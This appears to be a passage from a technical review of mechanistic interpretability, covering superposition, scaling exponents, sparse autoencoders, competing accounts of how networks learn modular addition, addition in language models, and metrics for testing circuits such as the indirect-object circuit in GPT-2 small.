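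Prieto and colleagues also obtained a circle without training any network, by applying principal component analysis, a standard linear method, to the records of which months occurred together. A circle of months in a language model may therefore reflect the statistics of text more than the way the model handles interference.

Their work also shows how much the claim of superposition depends on what counts as a feature. They say features are in linear superposition if their directions overlap and a linear decoder can still recover them accurately. This can happen when the features are partly redundant. For example, twelve months arranged on a circle occupy two dimensions, but a skeptic could describe them as one two-dimensional feature, the time of year. In nonlinear superposition, a nonlinear decoder recovers the features well enough, but no linear decoder does.

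In the original toy model, two features share one dimension, an example of nonlinear superposition. The network stores only h = x₁ − x₂. If the features are independent and vary equally, x₁ accounts for half of the variation in h, so a linear decoder can explain at most half of the variation in x₁. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that a decoder with a ReLU explains nearly all of the variation in x₁ once the features are rare enough.

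### Changing how the toy counts errors

The toy model's results also depend on how it measures error. Suppose only one feature is present at a time and the measure ignores errors on absent features. Then a linear network with a single dimension can store any number of features by giving them all the same direction. Its output is correct for the present feature and wrong for the others, but those errors are not counted. The network does not need the ReLU under this measure, but its output does not identify which feature was present.

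A language model is trained to predict text, so neither measure describes it exactly. It may ignore small amounts of interference that the original toy penalizes. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites work at Google DeepMind in which sparse autoencoders that rounded small values to zero performed better on a 7-billion-parameter model than those that did not. The post takes this as a sign that the toy treats small positive interference wrongly, though the DeepMind researchers did not draw that conclusion. An autoencoder's performance is only indirect evidence about the network it describes.

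### A numerical prediction about width

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) made the main attempt to derive a number from the toy network and check it against language models. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, they asked whether superposition could explain the exponent of the power law by which a language model's error falls as the model grows.

They trained a similar toy model in which the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to 1/i^α. To control the amount of superposition, they added a term to training that either shrank the directions or pushed them toward length 1.

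With little superposition, the network represents about m features and ignores the rest. Its loss depends on how often the ignored features occur, and for α greater than 1 it falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1). With strong superposition, the network represents far more features, and the loss comes from their overlaps. In m dimensions, the squared dot product of two random unit vectors averages 1/m, or 0.001 when m is 1,000. The loss grows with the square of the overlaps, so it should also fall as 1/m. In toy networks with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, the fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three patterns of feature frequency.

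Liu and colleagues then measured the losses of models from four open families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, on four collections of text. They fitted

L = C/m^β + L₀,

where β is the exponent and L₀ is the loss that would remain however wide the model became. The result was β = 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, implied 0.88 ± 0.06.

By Worrall's standard, this prediction has a good claim to be use-novel, even though the Chinchilla results appeared three years earlier and anyone could already have calculated from them that the exponent was close to 1. The predicted value comes from the geometry of overlapping directions, and Liu and colleagues did not adjust it to fit language models. They also left β free in the fit, so it could have come out far from 1.

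The test was less severe than the small error bars suggest. Of the 18 adjustable numbers in the fit, 16 were values of L₀, one for each combination of model family and text collection. The choice of L₀ can affect the exponent considerably. For example, if models with relative widths of 1, 2 and 4 have losses of 3, 2.5 and 2.25, the exponent is exactly 1 when L₀ is 2. If L₀ is 1.9, the average exponent between the narrowest and widest models is about 0.83, and if it is 2.1, about 1.29. Fitting many models together only partly limits this freedom.

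If the reported uncertainties are standard errors, both estimates also lie about two standard errors below 1. Wider models tend to be deeper too, and the toy has no depth. In slides for a December 2025 conference, Liu and colleagues fitted separate terms for width and depth and obtained exponents of 0.98 and 1.15. The width exponent is closer to the prediction, but they obtained it by adding a depth term, for which there is no prediction from the toy.

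### Other explanations of the same exponent

An exponent near 1 favors superposition only to the extent that other explanations make it less likely. Liu and colleagues discuss several:

| Explanation | How the loss falls | What determines the exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Strong superposition | 1/m if common features are not too dominant | Overlaps between directions |
| Little superposition | 1/m^(α−1) | How quickly feature frequencies fall |
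| Averaging of errors | 1/m | Many neurons doing the same job with independent errors |
| Fitting a smooth surface in the data | 1/N^(4/d), where N is the number of parameters | The dimension d of the surface |

Averaging and strong superposition make the same prediction, so the fitted exponent can't be used to decide between them. Liu and colleagues argue that averaging applies when a network has many neurons for each task, whereas a language model has too few neurons for its many features. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes something about language models that the exponent was supposed to help establish.

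The explanations that assume little superposition or a smooth surface can also match the data, if α is about 1.9 or d is about 11, respectively. Such a match would be weaker evidence, because someone would have chosen the value to fit. The observed exponent therefore favors strong superposition over these two explanations, unless independent measurements of α or d give the required values.

A better test would use data for which the explanations predict different exponents. When Liu and colleagues made common features much more frequent than rare ones, the toy's exponent under strong superposition rose to roughly 2(α − 1), compared with α − 1 when there was little superposition. At α = 2, these are 2 and 1. Someone could train language models of several widths on artificial text with such frequencies and measure the exponent. If the prediction for strong superposition failed, that would count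 against this explanation of the exponent, but it would not refute superposition altogether, because the formula is partly conjecture.

### Tokens as features

To apply the toy model to a language model, Liu and colleagues had to decide what the language model's features were. They treated each token in the vocabulary as one feature, which they call a "naive mapping", and examined only the output layer. This layer has one direction per token and turns the final activation into a score for every possible next token.

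A vocabulary may contain 50,000 tokens, while the activation has at most a few thousand dimensions. If every token has a nonzero direction, some of those directions must overlap, whatever the model has learned. Liu and colleagues found that every token's direction had a length above zero and concluded that the models were in strong superposition, a result the architecture almost guarantees. This result leaves open whether the middle layers represent more abstract features, such as sarcasm or a legal argument, in the same way.

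They also found that the mean squared overlap between the tokens' directions falls roughly as 1/m. Random directions have the same property, so an untrained output layer might well show it too. The measurement supports a step in their explanation of the loss, but by itself it is little evidence that training arranged the directions to control interference.

The mapping does lead to one bold prediction. If tokens are the only features that matter, the part of the loss caused by limited width should depart from its power law and vanish once a model has as many dimensions as its vocabulary has tokens. Liu and colleagues add that language may contain more independent features than tokens, in which case the power law would continue. The caveat is sensible, but with it, neither outcome would settle whether superposition causes the power law.

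### Interference weights

Superposition also affects the connections between features. In the pentagon, WᵀW connects each feature to itself, as the task requires, but also to its two neighbors with a weight of 0.31 and to the two farther features with a weight of −0.81. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these unwanted connections interference weights. A researcher trying to read an algorithm from a network's weights could mistake interference weights for part of the algorithm.

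Olah and colleagues wanted to explain a pattern researchers had seen in a real one-layer language model. Each feature had strong connections to a few output tokens that fitted its meaning and weak connections to many that did not. The strong connections tended to agree across two separately trained models, but many of the weak ones did not. A toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions produced a similar pattern.

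The match is suggestive, but Olah and colleagues chose the toy's settings to achieve it. They stopped its training early because that improved the match. The simple toy also didn't reproduce a case in which useful and unwanted connections were equally strong, so they built a more complicated one with 128 features in 16 dimensions. Even then, they couldn't keep all the properties they wanted when they trained the toy for longer. They describe the work as very preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in it.

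Their definition of an interference weight does allow a direct test, because removing such a weight should leave the model's loss unchanged or lower it. Checking every connection in a large model would take far too much computation, but they think researchers could check a small number. To distinguish superposition from ordinary noise in training, a researcher could also predict where the unwanted connections will be. For example, if the direction for Hebrew text overlaps with the direction for computer code, the Hebrew feature should have weak connections to the tokens that the code feature promotes.

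### Neurons and dictionaries

The evidence for superposition that researchers cite most directly comes from sparse autoencoders. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the features of Claude 3 Sonnet, credits the toy networks with prompting this line of research. A team at the research company Conjecture tried the method on artificial data with known features and recovered them almost exactly. The method can therefore find features in superposition, at least when the data fit its assumptions.

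*Representational Capacity* (2026) treats the readable latents found in language models as direct empirical evidence of superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, still describes superposition in large language models as "a hypothesis, not an established fact", partly because the same methods can find readable features where there is no superposition.

A small example supports the more cautious view. Suppose a network represents two features along perpendicular directions, with no superposition. When both features equal 1, an autoencoder with directions of length 1 can describe the activation with two latents of 1 each, or with a single latent of √2 (about 1.41) for the combination. Training penalizes the sum of the latents, so it favors the single latent. The trained dictionary may therefore contain three readable latents in two dimensions, although the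 network represents only two features.

Larger dictionaries add to the problem through feature splitting, in which several latents divide up what a smaller dictionary, or the network itself, represents as one feature, so the number of latents is a poor estimate of the number of features. Shi and colleagues also report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

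Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either, since features whose directions don't overlap can also produce them. Conversely, a transformer could have a block of neurons with one clear role each and still use superposition in the residual stream, where no activation function makes individual entries special. The recent evidence that most neurons have one main role therefore weakens an old argument for superposition but doesn't rule out superposition.

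### Testing for superposition inside a language model

Language models probably represent more features than they have dimensions. This is hard to avoid for tokens, because a model must distinguish far more of them than it has dimensions. For abstract features in the middle layers, the support consists of a plausible argument that the toy result carries over to large models and several kinds of indirect evidence. There is much less evidence that large models share the specific geometry of the original toy model, and the clusters and circles found in real models are evidence against treating its regular shapes as typical.

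Shi and colleagues' definition suggests a more direct test of the claim about the middle layers. It requires the features' directions to overlap and a single decoder to recover every feature to a stated accuracy. A researcher could label a large body of text with more properties than the layer has dimensions, find a direction for each, and train one decoder to recover them all on fresh text. The properties must not come from a dictionary trained on the same layer, or the test would be partly circular.

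The number of dimensions needed to recover features depends on the decoder. According to Shi and colleagues, a linear decoder that works for every combination of k active features needs almost k² dimensions as k grows, while sparse optimization, a more powerful method, needs only about k times a logarithmic factor. But sparse optimization might recover information that the network's own next layer can't use. A fair test would restrict the decoder to something the next layer could compute, such as a linear map followed by a simple nonlinear function.

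The researcher would also have to rule out redundancy. Five thousand properties could be combinations of five hundred, and a layer with a thousand dimensions could then represent them without nonlinear superposition. Before examining the network, she could test whether a thousand numbers are enough to rebuild all the labels. As a null control, she could run the same procedure on an untrained network. A decoder can recover a property that the network never uses, so she could also change the activation along a sample of the directions and predict how the output should change.

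## When several explanations fit the same network: the case of modular addition

A researcher can know every weight in a small network, run it on every possible input, and still find that two or more incompatible explanations of how it works fit the results equally well. This problem is called underdetermination. It is often temporary, because the explanations predict different results for an experiment that nobody has run yet. It is more serious if the explanations predict the same result for every test that researchers allow, because more tests of the same kind can't distinguish between them.

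Which explanations researchers can rule out therefore depends on which tests they allow. If two methods of addition always give the right answer, researchers can't tell them apart from the network's answers alone, but they often can by also changing activations inside the network. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, borrow the statistical term "identifiable" for an explanation that is the only one to meet a fixed set of criteria for validity.

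Modular addition is a good test case. The networks that learn it are small and researchers can check every input, yet several teams have published different accounts of how these networks work.

### Adding with waves

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 = 7. They used 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network soon memorized these pairs, but it needed about 10,000 passes through them to get nearly all the other pairs right, an example of grokking.

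On their account, the network treats each number as an angle. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The number a becomes the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), and the network combines the pairs for a and b according to two identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

It then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc),

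which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

For 3 + 4 modulo 5 with k = 1, each step around the circle is 72 degrees. The number 3 becomes (−0.81, −0.59) and 4 becomes (0.31, −0.95). The identities give (−0.25 − 0.56, −0.18 + 0.77), or (−0.81, 0.59), which is the pair for 2. The scores for the answers 0 to 4 are −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81, so the network outputs 2.

With a modulus of 113, a single frequency separates the answers poorly. At k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the wrong answers on either side of it score 0.998. The network mainly used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and its two neighbors score about −2.

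### What the weights and ablations showed

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the network's weights and activations rose and fell periodically as the input numbers increased. Because this pattern suggested the hypothesis, it is weak evidence for it. The first identity provided a stricter test, since it requires the products cos(wa)cos(wb) and sin(wa)sin(wb) to have coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. Unequal coefficients would leave a part that depends on a − b, which doesn't help find the sum. At frequency 14, the measured coefficients were 44.6 and −43.6. Across the five frequencies, the predicted waves explained between 93 and 98 percent of the variation in the combinations of neuron activations that the output weights use.

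The team also intervened on the network, replacing the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas that each contained waves of a single frequency. The loss rose by only 3 percent. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 percent. When the team removed the ten directions, two per frequency, through which the neurons influence the answer, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27. A network that gave every answer the same probability would have a loss of 4.73.

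These results are strong evidence that the network chooses its answer using a few waves in a + b. They are weaker evidence about how it produces those waves, because any method that produces the same waves would pass most of the tests.

The Fourier account of a network that computes sums is more than a choice of wording. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) points out that waves can express any function of a + b, apart from its average, but so can a set of on-off switches, one for each possible sum. Finding that a neuron's activity depends only on the sum therefore doesn't favor waves over switches. The evidence for waves is that the network relied on only five of the 56 frequencies available at modulus 113, whereas a switch for a single number spreads its variation equally over all of them, at about 1.8 percent each.

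### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that a network can produce these waves in another way. They gave the name "Clock" to the method Nanda's team had described. The Clock has to multiply a wave in a by a wave in b, which attention can do because it scales the information from one token by an amount that depends on other tokens. Zhong and colleagues proposed that networks without this ability instead use the Pizza, which averages the positions of a and b on the circle.

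On a 12-hour clock face, the average of the positions of 1 and 3 lies inside the circle in the direction of 2. The average of 7 and 9, which also add up to 4, lies in the opposite direction, toward 8. All pairs that add up to 4 have averages on the line through 2 and 8. The network only has to find the line, and for this it needs absolute values, which neurons can compute because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The method fails for numbers opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their average is always the center of the circle. The resulting score is

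|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are.

Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers trained to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed to treat both input positions alike. Under the Pizza account, a small change to the vector for a should affect the output in the same way as an equal change to the vector for b. The two effects had a similarity of 99 percent in the fixed-attention network and 33 percent in the ordinary one. But fixed attention makes a high similarity likely whatever the neurons do afterwards, so this result is weaker evidence for the Pizza account than it seems.

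The pattern of output scores is better evidence. The researchers measured it on a scale from 0 to 1, where low values mean the right answer's score depends heavily on the distance between a and b. The fixed-attention network got 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. The researchers then kept only one circle of number representations at a time. The fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at particular distances, as the Pizza predicts, while the ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on distance. With one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores. But the Clock formula explained 75 percent of the same variation, so a researcher who hadn't thought of the Pizza might have accepted the Clock as a reasonable approximation.

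When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention, networks switched fairly sharply from one pattern to the other. Many networks fitted neither pattern. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34 percent arranged their number representations in circles by a strict measure. The figure was 6 to 12 percent for transformers with two to four layers. The team left most of these other networks unexplained.

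### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of the same algorithm. They compare this algorithm with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 11 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 5. The match with the theorem is only approximate, because a prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by. Each neuron responds to a group of numbers that are close together on the circle for its frequency, and the groups for several frequencies have only the right answer in common.

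This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that, if neurons compute waves, the number needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus. For modulus 113, their formula implies at least a 50% chance that, with four random frequencies, the right answer outscores every other answer by more than a tenth of the maximum score. They then counted the frequencies in networks trained on many moduli, and logarithmic curves fitted the counts closely. This result supports the abstract algorithm, but the prediction is the same whether a network carries it out with the Clock or the Pizza.

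In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) address that difference by examining the inputs to the first layer of neurons, before the ReLU. In a Clock network that they downloaded from Zhong's team, two dimensions captured more than 99 percent of the variation in these inputs at one frequency, and the points formed the disc that the Pizza predicts. Across hundreds of other trained networks, ordinary and fixed attention led to very similar arrangements. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

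Their result is compatible with the measurements of Nanda's team, who fitted products of waves to the neurons' activations after the ReLU. Applying a ReLU to a sum of two waves creates such products, so those fits left open whether attention or the neurons did the multiplying. The newer evidence favors the neurons, but a shared geometry before the ReLU does not by itself explain why the output scores of Zhong's two networks differed so much.

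This is temporary underdetermination, since a further experiment could help settle it. A researcher could fix the attention in a supposed Clock network at its average over all inputs and check whether the network still adds correctly. Accuracy should collapse if attention does the multiplying, but stay mostly intact if the neurons do it.

### Shuffles instead of sums

A similar dispute arose over networks that learn other group operations. A group is a set of things with a rule for combining any two of them, subject to a few conditions. The numbers modulo 113 form a group under addition. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards also form a group, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other.

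Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a general version of the Fourier algorithm. It uses representations, which assign a matrix ρ(g) to each group element g so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). In this algorithm, the network multiplies the matrices for a and b and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. The trace is greatest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)).

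In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on shuffles of five and six cards. They concluded instead that the networks sorted shuffles into cosets, which are equal-sized classes based on a smaller group inside the larger one. For instance, the 120 shuffles of five cards fall into five classes of 24 according to where the ace ends up. If one shuffle moves the ace to third place and the next moves the third card to the top, the combined shuffle puts the ace on top. Enough facts like this identify the combined shuffle.

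To test this, Stander and colleagues measured how much a neuron's activity varied among shuffles in the same coset. Almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, which matched the cosets of some smaller group. McCracken and colleagues say this work refutes the claim that the representation algorithm is universal.

The measurement separates the accounts less cleanly than that suggests. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) analyzes functions that are constant on cosets and are also combinations of the entries of a single representation. In the ace example, a shuffle can be represented as a table of zeros and ones that records where each card goes. Each entry is constant on cosets because it depends on the position of only one card, so a neuron that computes such an entry fits both accounts. Wu and colleagues therefore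 asked which account was complete enough to prove that a trained network is accurate. Their own account, which combines elements of both, gave useful guarantees for many networks, while the earlier accounts alone did not.

### How general is the Fourier solution?

Recent work has found Fourier features in a wider range of networks. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks without attention to add modulo 23. Each of the 512 neurons settled on one frequency, and together they covered all 11 available frequencies. They explain each neuron's single frequency as the result of competition within the neuron. Training amplifies the frequency that starts out strongest and has the best-aligned input and output waves, until it dominates the rest. Their proofs mostly concern neurons that square their input, but their experiments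 used ReLU.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, tested a very different system, a model that received pictures of two letters from A to W, standing for the numbers 0 to 22, and had to draw the letter for the sum. Its attention layer contained separate waves in a and b at four frequencies. The next stage contained mostly products of these waves, with the signs that the identities require. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same algorithm in a recurrent network, which processes its input one step at a time, and supports this with interventions on the weights. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a network that had to add the values of variables also contained a neuron that closely matched the predicted wave.

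Training does not always make a neuron settle on a single frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proves that from some starting weights, a single ReLU neuron switches off permanently during training, with its weights spread equally over all frequencies. But one neuron can't learn modular addition, so the proof is compatible with Fourier solutions in networks that do learn it.

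Selective citation is probably a greater worry. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circular structure "a robust empirical regularity" and cites seven studies, including the one by Zhong and colleagues. But by that study's own measure, most of its transformers did not have circular number representations.

The outcome also depends on how researchers train the network. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained four-layer networks without attention to add modulo 97. None of five networks using a smooth alternative to ReLU learned to add unseen pairs under one set of training settings, but all five did under another. A claim about what networks learn therefore has to state the training conditions, and success on unseen pairs is not enough to show that a network uses waves.

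### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

The disputes over modular addition might exist only because researchers have not yet run the right experiments. Méloux and colleagues looked for a deeper problem by studying networks so small that they could list and test every candidate explanation. Their networks computed simple logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

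They tested two common strategies. One is to find a part of the network that reproduces the whole network's behavior, then work out what each component of that part computes. The other is to start with an algorithm and look for activations that correspond to its intermediate values. Neither strategy gave a unique answer. In one XOR network, 85 different circuits reproduced the behavior perfectly, and each had about 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

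A simple case shows why so many explanations can fit. Suppose a network computes XOR, which is true when "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false, and one of its neurons has activation A + B, which is 0, 1 or 2. A researcher who counts any activation above 0.5 as "true" will conclude that the neuron computes "or", while one who sets the threshold at 1.5 will conclude that it computes "and". Both descriptions are correct for all four inputs, so running the network again won't help researchers choose between them.

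Larger networks had more valid explanations because they contained more circuits and allowed more ways to match activations to an algorithm. Training a network on several tasks at once tended to reduce the number of valid explanations. Tiny logical networks may exaggerate the problem, since four possible inputs constrain an explanation very little. Even so, the study shows that an explanation can meet common criteria perfectly without being the only one that does.

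One reply is that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets us predict and control what a network does. This is reasonable when the competing explanations agree about the results of anything we want to do. But an engineer who knows of only one circuit behind a behavior may disable it, expecting the behavior to stop, and find that other circuits still produce it.

The other reply is to adopt stricter criteria. Méloux and colleagues mention a framework that requires an explanation to pass several kinds of test. A researcher could, for instance, require an explanation to predict both the final output and the result of changing any intermediate value. This would eliminate many candidates, including some that only happen to match the network on normal inputs. The stricter requirement would not settle whether the neuron with activation A + B computes "or" or "and", because the activation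 carries the information for both. In that case it is better to report the activation itself than to choose one of the descriptions.

### Do language models add the same way?

Language models learn arithmetic from text and add ordinary numbers, so they may not use the methods of small networks trained on modular addition. But several studies have found waves in them too. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on addition problems and decomposed its activations into frequencies. The important components included waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The researchers then removed selected frequencies from different parts of the model. They found that attention layers mainly used short periods to determine properties such as whether the answer is even, while the blocks of neurons mainly used long periods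 to estimate the answer's size.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with between 6 and 8 billion parameters. They fitted the activations for the numbers from 0 to 99 with a straight line plus waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call this fit a generalized helix. Patching activations rebuilt from the fit into the models preserved much of the effect of the real activations. They propose that the models combine the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b using a version of the Clock.

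Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined individual neurons in similar models and came to a different conclusion. They used interventions to find the neurons that matter most for arithmetic, then classified them by the inputs that activate them. Many of these neurons followed simple rules. For example, a neuron might activate when one of the numbers fell within a certain range, then promote answers that fit. They argue that the models add by combining many such rules, a "bag of heuristics", instead of following a general algorithm. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly splits addition into parts. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the size of the sum along one path and computed its last digit, 5, along another.

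The helix and the heuristics may partly be descriptions of the same thing. Let s be the sum of two numbers, and suppose a neuron computes

ReLU(cos(36° × (s − 5)) − 0.9).

The neuron is active only if the sum s ends in 5, because the cosine is 1 for those sums and at most 0.81 for the rest. A researcher will find a wave with period 10 in the neuron's input and a rule about last digits in its output. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue more broadly in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that language models use compact, general circuits alongside cruder heuristics.

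The toy account's best-supported claim about language models is that they represent numbers with a few waves and use these waves to add. The specific frequencies differ, because in the toy networks they depend on the random starting weights, whereas the language models' periods of 2, 5 and 10 suit decimal notation. The claim that language models multiply waves, as the Clock requires, has much less support, especially now that the Clock is in doubt even for the small networks that inspired it.

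An intervention could help distinguish a general algorithm from a collection of local rules. A researcher could rotate the period-10 wave for one input number by 36 degrees, which corresponds to adding 1 to its last digit. If the model uses one general algorithm, the last digit of the answer should go up by 1 for nearly all pairs of numbers, with 9 becoming 0. If it uses separate rules for different ranges, the rotation should work for some pairs and fail for others, with failures clustered where particular rules apply.

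## How simplified circuits are tested

Researchers could run every possible input through the networks that learned modular addition. They can't do this for a language model's behavior, so they judge a proposed circuit from samples of text and from interventions.

Claiming that a circuit carries out a behavior means claiming that the circuit's parts are enough to produce the behavior, that the rest of the network contributes little to it, and that each part plays the role the explanation gives it. Some of these claims can be true when others are false.

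### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues described a circuit in GPT-2 small that became one of the most studied in any language model. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time.

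The team measured this preference in logits, the scores a model gives to tokens before converting them into probabilities. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the wrong name's. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable.

According to Wang and colleagues, the model finds the names, rules out the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use this to turn the attention of later heads away from John. Name mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including these three.

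"Interpretability in the Wild" tested the roles of some attention heads separately. To check whether name mover heads copy names, the researchers passed the model's early representation of a name through a head's weights, as if the head attended only to that name. For each of the three name mover heads, the name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in over 95 percent of trials, compared with under 20 percent for an average head.

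They also found that the S-inhibition heads receive information mainly about where the repeated name first occurred, and less about which name it is. When they altered the position information from earlier heads, the logit difference fell at least 88 percent as much as when they altered the S-inhibition heads themselves. Substituting activations from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position caused less than 8 percent of that fall.

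### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To run the circuit by itself, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated the attention heads outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that contain three different names. These averages keep the grammar of the sentence but remove the information about which name occurs twice.

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit then matches the whole network. A common measure is the share of the logit difference that it recovers:

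share recovered = 100 × (C_right − C_wrong) / (M_right − M_wrong),

where C marks the circuit's logits and M the full model's. If the model gives "Mary" 15 and "John" 11, and the circuit gives them 13 and 10, the circuit recovers 100 × 3/4 = 75 percent. The indirect-object circuit recovered 87 percent.

A faithful circuit can still leave out much of the mechanism. Suppose a network contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough. An account that mentions only one of them is perfectly faithful. Completeness rules out such an account by requiring that the circuit and the model stay similar when researchers remove the same parts from both. For every set K of the circuit's parts,

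|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, where F is the average logit difference and C∖K means the circuit without K. If K is the whole of the circuit that the account mentions, nothing remains of that circuit, but the model still works because it has the other one.

Similarly, when the team ablated all the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over. The team added eight of these to the circuit as backup name mover heads.

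Testing completeness fully is impractical, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The circuit passed when Wang and colleagues tested random sets and whole classes of heads. They then searched for damaging sets by adding one part at a time, and found some that produced a gap of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original logit difference. These sets showed that the circuit was incomplete, but the team could not interpret most of them.

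Minimality guards against the opposite mistake of including too much, since the entire network is always faithful and complete. For every part v, there should be some set K for which

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. Every head in the circuit made a difference of at least 1 percent of the model's logit difference under some condition. This is a lenient standard, because the researchers could choose the condition in which a head mattered.

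Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the right name's score. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46. Judged on faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would have ranked higher, even though it omitted known parts of the mechanism.

The account did lead to a successful new prediction. If the model rules out repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. When the team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model favored the wrong name 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when the inserted sentence mentioned John instead. This supports the idea that the model detects repetition, but it is weak evidence for the roles assigned to particular heads, because any account based on repetition predicts the same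 result.

The team also left the blocks of neurons intact throughout. Ablating all the blocks after the first layer destroyed the ability, so the 26 heads are enough only in combination with these blocks.

### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

Researchers usually have a story about what information each part of a circuit carries. Causal scrubbing, which a team at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, turns the story into an equality that can fail. Suppose a component supposedly carries only the quantity g(x), such as the position of the repeated name. If g(x′) = g(x), then replacing the component's activation on input x with its activation on x′ should not matter. Researchers make all the replacements that the story permits and check whether

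average performance after the replacements = average original performance.

The test with a different repeated name in the same position was a small version of this. The full method follows each path through the network separately. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), this is often infeasible because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. A vague explanation also passes too easily, because if every component may depend on the whole input, none of the replacements the explanation permits can change anything.

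Causal abstraction compares the network with a simpler algorithm. In the notation of Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, the condition is

τ(State(network, x, ω(i))) ≈ State(algorithm, x, i).

Here, i is a change to one of the algorithm's variables, ω translates it into a change inside the network, and τ translates the network's activations back into the algorithm's variables.

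Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. She runs it on 1 + 2 + 3, but replaces the part of the activation that supposedly holds S with the same part from a run on 4 + 5 + 6. If she is right, S is now 9 and the network should answer 12. The share of such swaps that give the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

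The result depends on how freely she may choose the translation. If the activations at some layer differ for every input, a sufficiently flexible translation can work like a lookup table. To set S to 9 and keep c at 3, it inserts the entire activation for 4 + 5 + 3, and the network outputs 12 simply because it can add. The same method would "confirm" that the network first computes b + c, or almost any other algorithm that gives correct answers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites work by Sutter and colleagues in which causal abstraction methods produced explanations even for random networks.

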